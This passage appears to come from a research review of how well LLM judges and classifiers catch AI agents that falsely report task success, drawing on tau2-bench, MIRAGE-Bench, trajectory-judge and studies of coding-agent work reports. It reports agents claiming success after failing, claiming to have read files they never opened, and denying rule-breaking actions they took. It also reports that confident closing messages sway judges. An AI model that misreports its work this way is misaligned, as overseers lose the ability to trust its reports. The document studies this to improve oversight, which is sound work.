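Advani gave five judges about 300 tau2-bench runs, split roughly evenly between false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence level, and Advani converted these responses into a failure score. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones. For the last column, the judges received the full task specification, including the expected actions, along with the complete record.

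| Judge | Full record | No closing message | Checklist | No agent messages | Turn by turn | With specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.517 | 0.545 | 0.535 | – |
| o3-mini (2025) | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.513 | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.494 | 0.545 | 0.458 | 0.529 |
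| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.528 |

No combination had an AUROC above 0.65, and most were close to 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing. With about 100 runs in each class, an AUROC of 0.55 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so many of the differences between prompts could be due to chance.

Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. That would fit the difficulty judges had finding evidence in long documents. But the paper describes a record format that cuts tool arguments to 200 characters and tool results to 300. If the judges read records in that format, some of the evidence they needed may have been missing.

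### What a confident closing message does

Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. The agent failed in both, so a judge that rated both kinds of run equally likely to have failed would have an AUROC of 0.5. Across all 25 combinations of judge and prompt without the specification, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. An AUROC of 0.2 means that, given one run of each kind, the judge rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed 80% of the time. Advani attributes this to judges treating confident language as evidence of completion.

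A low AUROC for separating false successes from honest failures does not by itself show that a judge is bad, because an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed. A judge that was 80% sure every false success had failed, and 95% sure every honest failure had, would catch every false success and still have an AUROC of 0. The comparison with true successes is better evidence that the judges do badly.

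The closing message also can't explain the whole effect. The range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes results from prompts that removed the closing message or everything the agent wrote. In the comparison with true successes, removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08. Other parts of the record must make false successes look more complete. For example, the record of an agent that gives up may include a call to the tool that transfers the customer to a person.

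A small experiment better isolates the effect of wording. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honestly reported failures as confident claims of success, and left the rest of each record unchanged. The confident wording changed the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 11 of 45 cases each (24%).

On AppWorld, the judges saw a list of the agent's calls to the apps and no closing message. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC, 0.537, when given a checklist stating that an agent that only reads data can't complete a task that requires a change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.368 to 0.274 when given the task and the checklist. But this test also compared false successes with honest failures and included no successful runs. A judge that correctly and confidently failed all 200 runs would have scored 0.5, so 0.537 doesn't measure how well GPT-4o can tell a false success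 from a real one.

### A detector that counts phrases

Advani's detector is a conventional classifier. On tau2-bench, it treats the closing message as a set of words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to those that are rare in other messages, and learns from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, well above any judge's. The AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained the detector on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse.

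The detector does not check the database, and the labels give it an advantage, because a run counts as a false success only if it contains one of the set phrases, while a true success can end in any way. Two of the detector's strongest signals were "has been" and "successfully", but Advani found that removing the 30 strongest signals lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. However, that test allowed runs of the same task in both the training and test data, so the detector could have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

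Advani also reports that the detector caught 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of all runs, while the best judge caught 13%. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the detector and about 45% of those used to test the judge. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of all runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC values, 0.83 for the detector and 0.64 for the judge, are a fairer comparison.

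On AppWorld, the detector reads the sequence of calls and reaches 0.95. But it predicts whether a failed agent recorded "success" or "fail", which anyone can look up in the database.

### Judging one decision at a time

Judges did much better in *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which freezes an agent just before a decision that is easy to get wrong and asks a model for the next action. In one case, the agent has to message Mark Johnson about his password. It tries to open his chat, but the screen still shows the chat with Mike Chen. The model hallucinates if it acts as though the switch worked and sends Mark's message to Mike.

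The judge labels each action as hallucinated, incomplete or faithful. When used as the judge on 160 actions, o4-mini (2025) matched the human labels 75.6% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) each matched them 76.9% of the time. Claude recognised 89.5% of the hallucinated actions, Gemini 80.6% and o4-mini 78.9%.

Zhang and colleagues give no false alarm rate, but their figures limit how high it could be. The three labels were about equally common, so Claude must have been right on about 71% of the other actions. Even if all its mistakes on those actions were false alarms, its balanced accuracy would be about 0.80.

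The judge had several advantages over the judges on tau2-bench. It assessed a single decision, and its prompt described the kind of mistake to look for. It also saw the agent's reasoning, where the agent could state its false belief, as when one wrote that it "should now be in a chat window with Huang Jie". The researchers had kept only situations where the context contained enough evidence to make the right decision. These hallucinated actions contradict something on the screen, while the error behind a false success on tau2-bench may be a step that the agent never took.

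### The same judge with and without the steps

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested the effect of showing a judge more of the record. A scripted agent handled customer-support cases correctly in 100 runs, and Mohammadi made 300 more runs, each by inserting one fault into a correct run. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small 2024 model.

When given only the request and the final reply, the judge caught 61% of the faults and flagged 33% of the sound runs. Much of that recall did not come from detecting faults, because four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged. For those types, the judge saw the same text in the faulty run and the sound one, and flagged both equally often.

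When the judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught 86% of the faults and flagged none of the 100 sound runs. On the four hidden fault types, it achieved most of this improvement when it saw the steps but was asked only about the reply. A judge can therefore find faults in a whole record, at least when the record is short, the prompt gives the correct procedure and there is only one fault. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged every sound run.

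The step-by-step judge missed most cases of the fault closest to false success. Mohammadi added an invented promise to the agent's reply in 50 runs, and the judge caught nine of them. It was much better at checking what the agent did than what the agent told the customer.

### Stronger judges in late 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of Advani's judge tests with a late-2026 model. The closest evidence comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of real programming sessions. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong place.

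The judge, OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra, could read the record of the agent's work up to the report. The false alarm rates can be derived from the published results.

| Instructions to GPT-6 Astra | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find any unfaithful claims | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Check each claim, guided by a list of error types | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

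Even with the plain request, balanced accuracy was 0.78, well above the 0.64 of the best tau2-bench judge, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to the newer model alone. The guided version detected, for instance, that a page with a "Load more" button lacked the "infinite scroll" the agent reported.

The recall of 0.87 may be an overestimate. It covers only the claims that Yang and colleagues had extracted from the reports, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. The test also doesn't show whether the list of error types or the claim-by-claim procedure produced the result.

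Another approach uses a program to gather the evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review large sets of files. A program listed the files from which the agent had received at least one line, and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared this list with the agent's report.

In a study by Smyth and colleagues, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. One agent opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete reviews, but the study did not compare its verdicts with human labels.

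### When the record misleads

An agent's message can also hide something it did. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on banking rules. In 26.1% of 287 episodes with a violation, two judges agreed that the agent had denied an action it had carried out. Anyone who read only the messages would have counted these episodes as correct refusals.

Even the full record can be wrong about the system. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched, because it never returned more than 20. A judge that checks the agent's answer against this output will accept the false count. Three judges each accepted 30 unsupported answers based on such outputs, then rejected all 30 after the researchers corrected the outputs' wording.

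Checking the system's final state avoids some of these problems. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the application's state agreed with people on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a language-model judge that worked from the agent's actions and screenshots agreed on 95. Judges can do better on some tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best ones, built on GPT and Gemini models, were 88% to 95% accurate on four sets of phone tasks. But they sometimes marked successful runs as failures because a change, such as a deleted database entry, was not visible on the screen.

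A program that checks whether an agent completed its task needs a specification of the correct final state, which is easier to write for a test than for a new customer request. In *Veritas* (2026), a model writes the program from the task description. For tau2-bench, the resulting checker reads the conversation and compares the database before and after the run.
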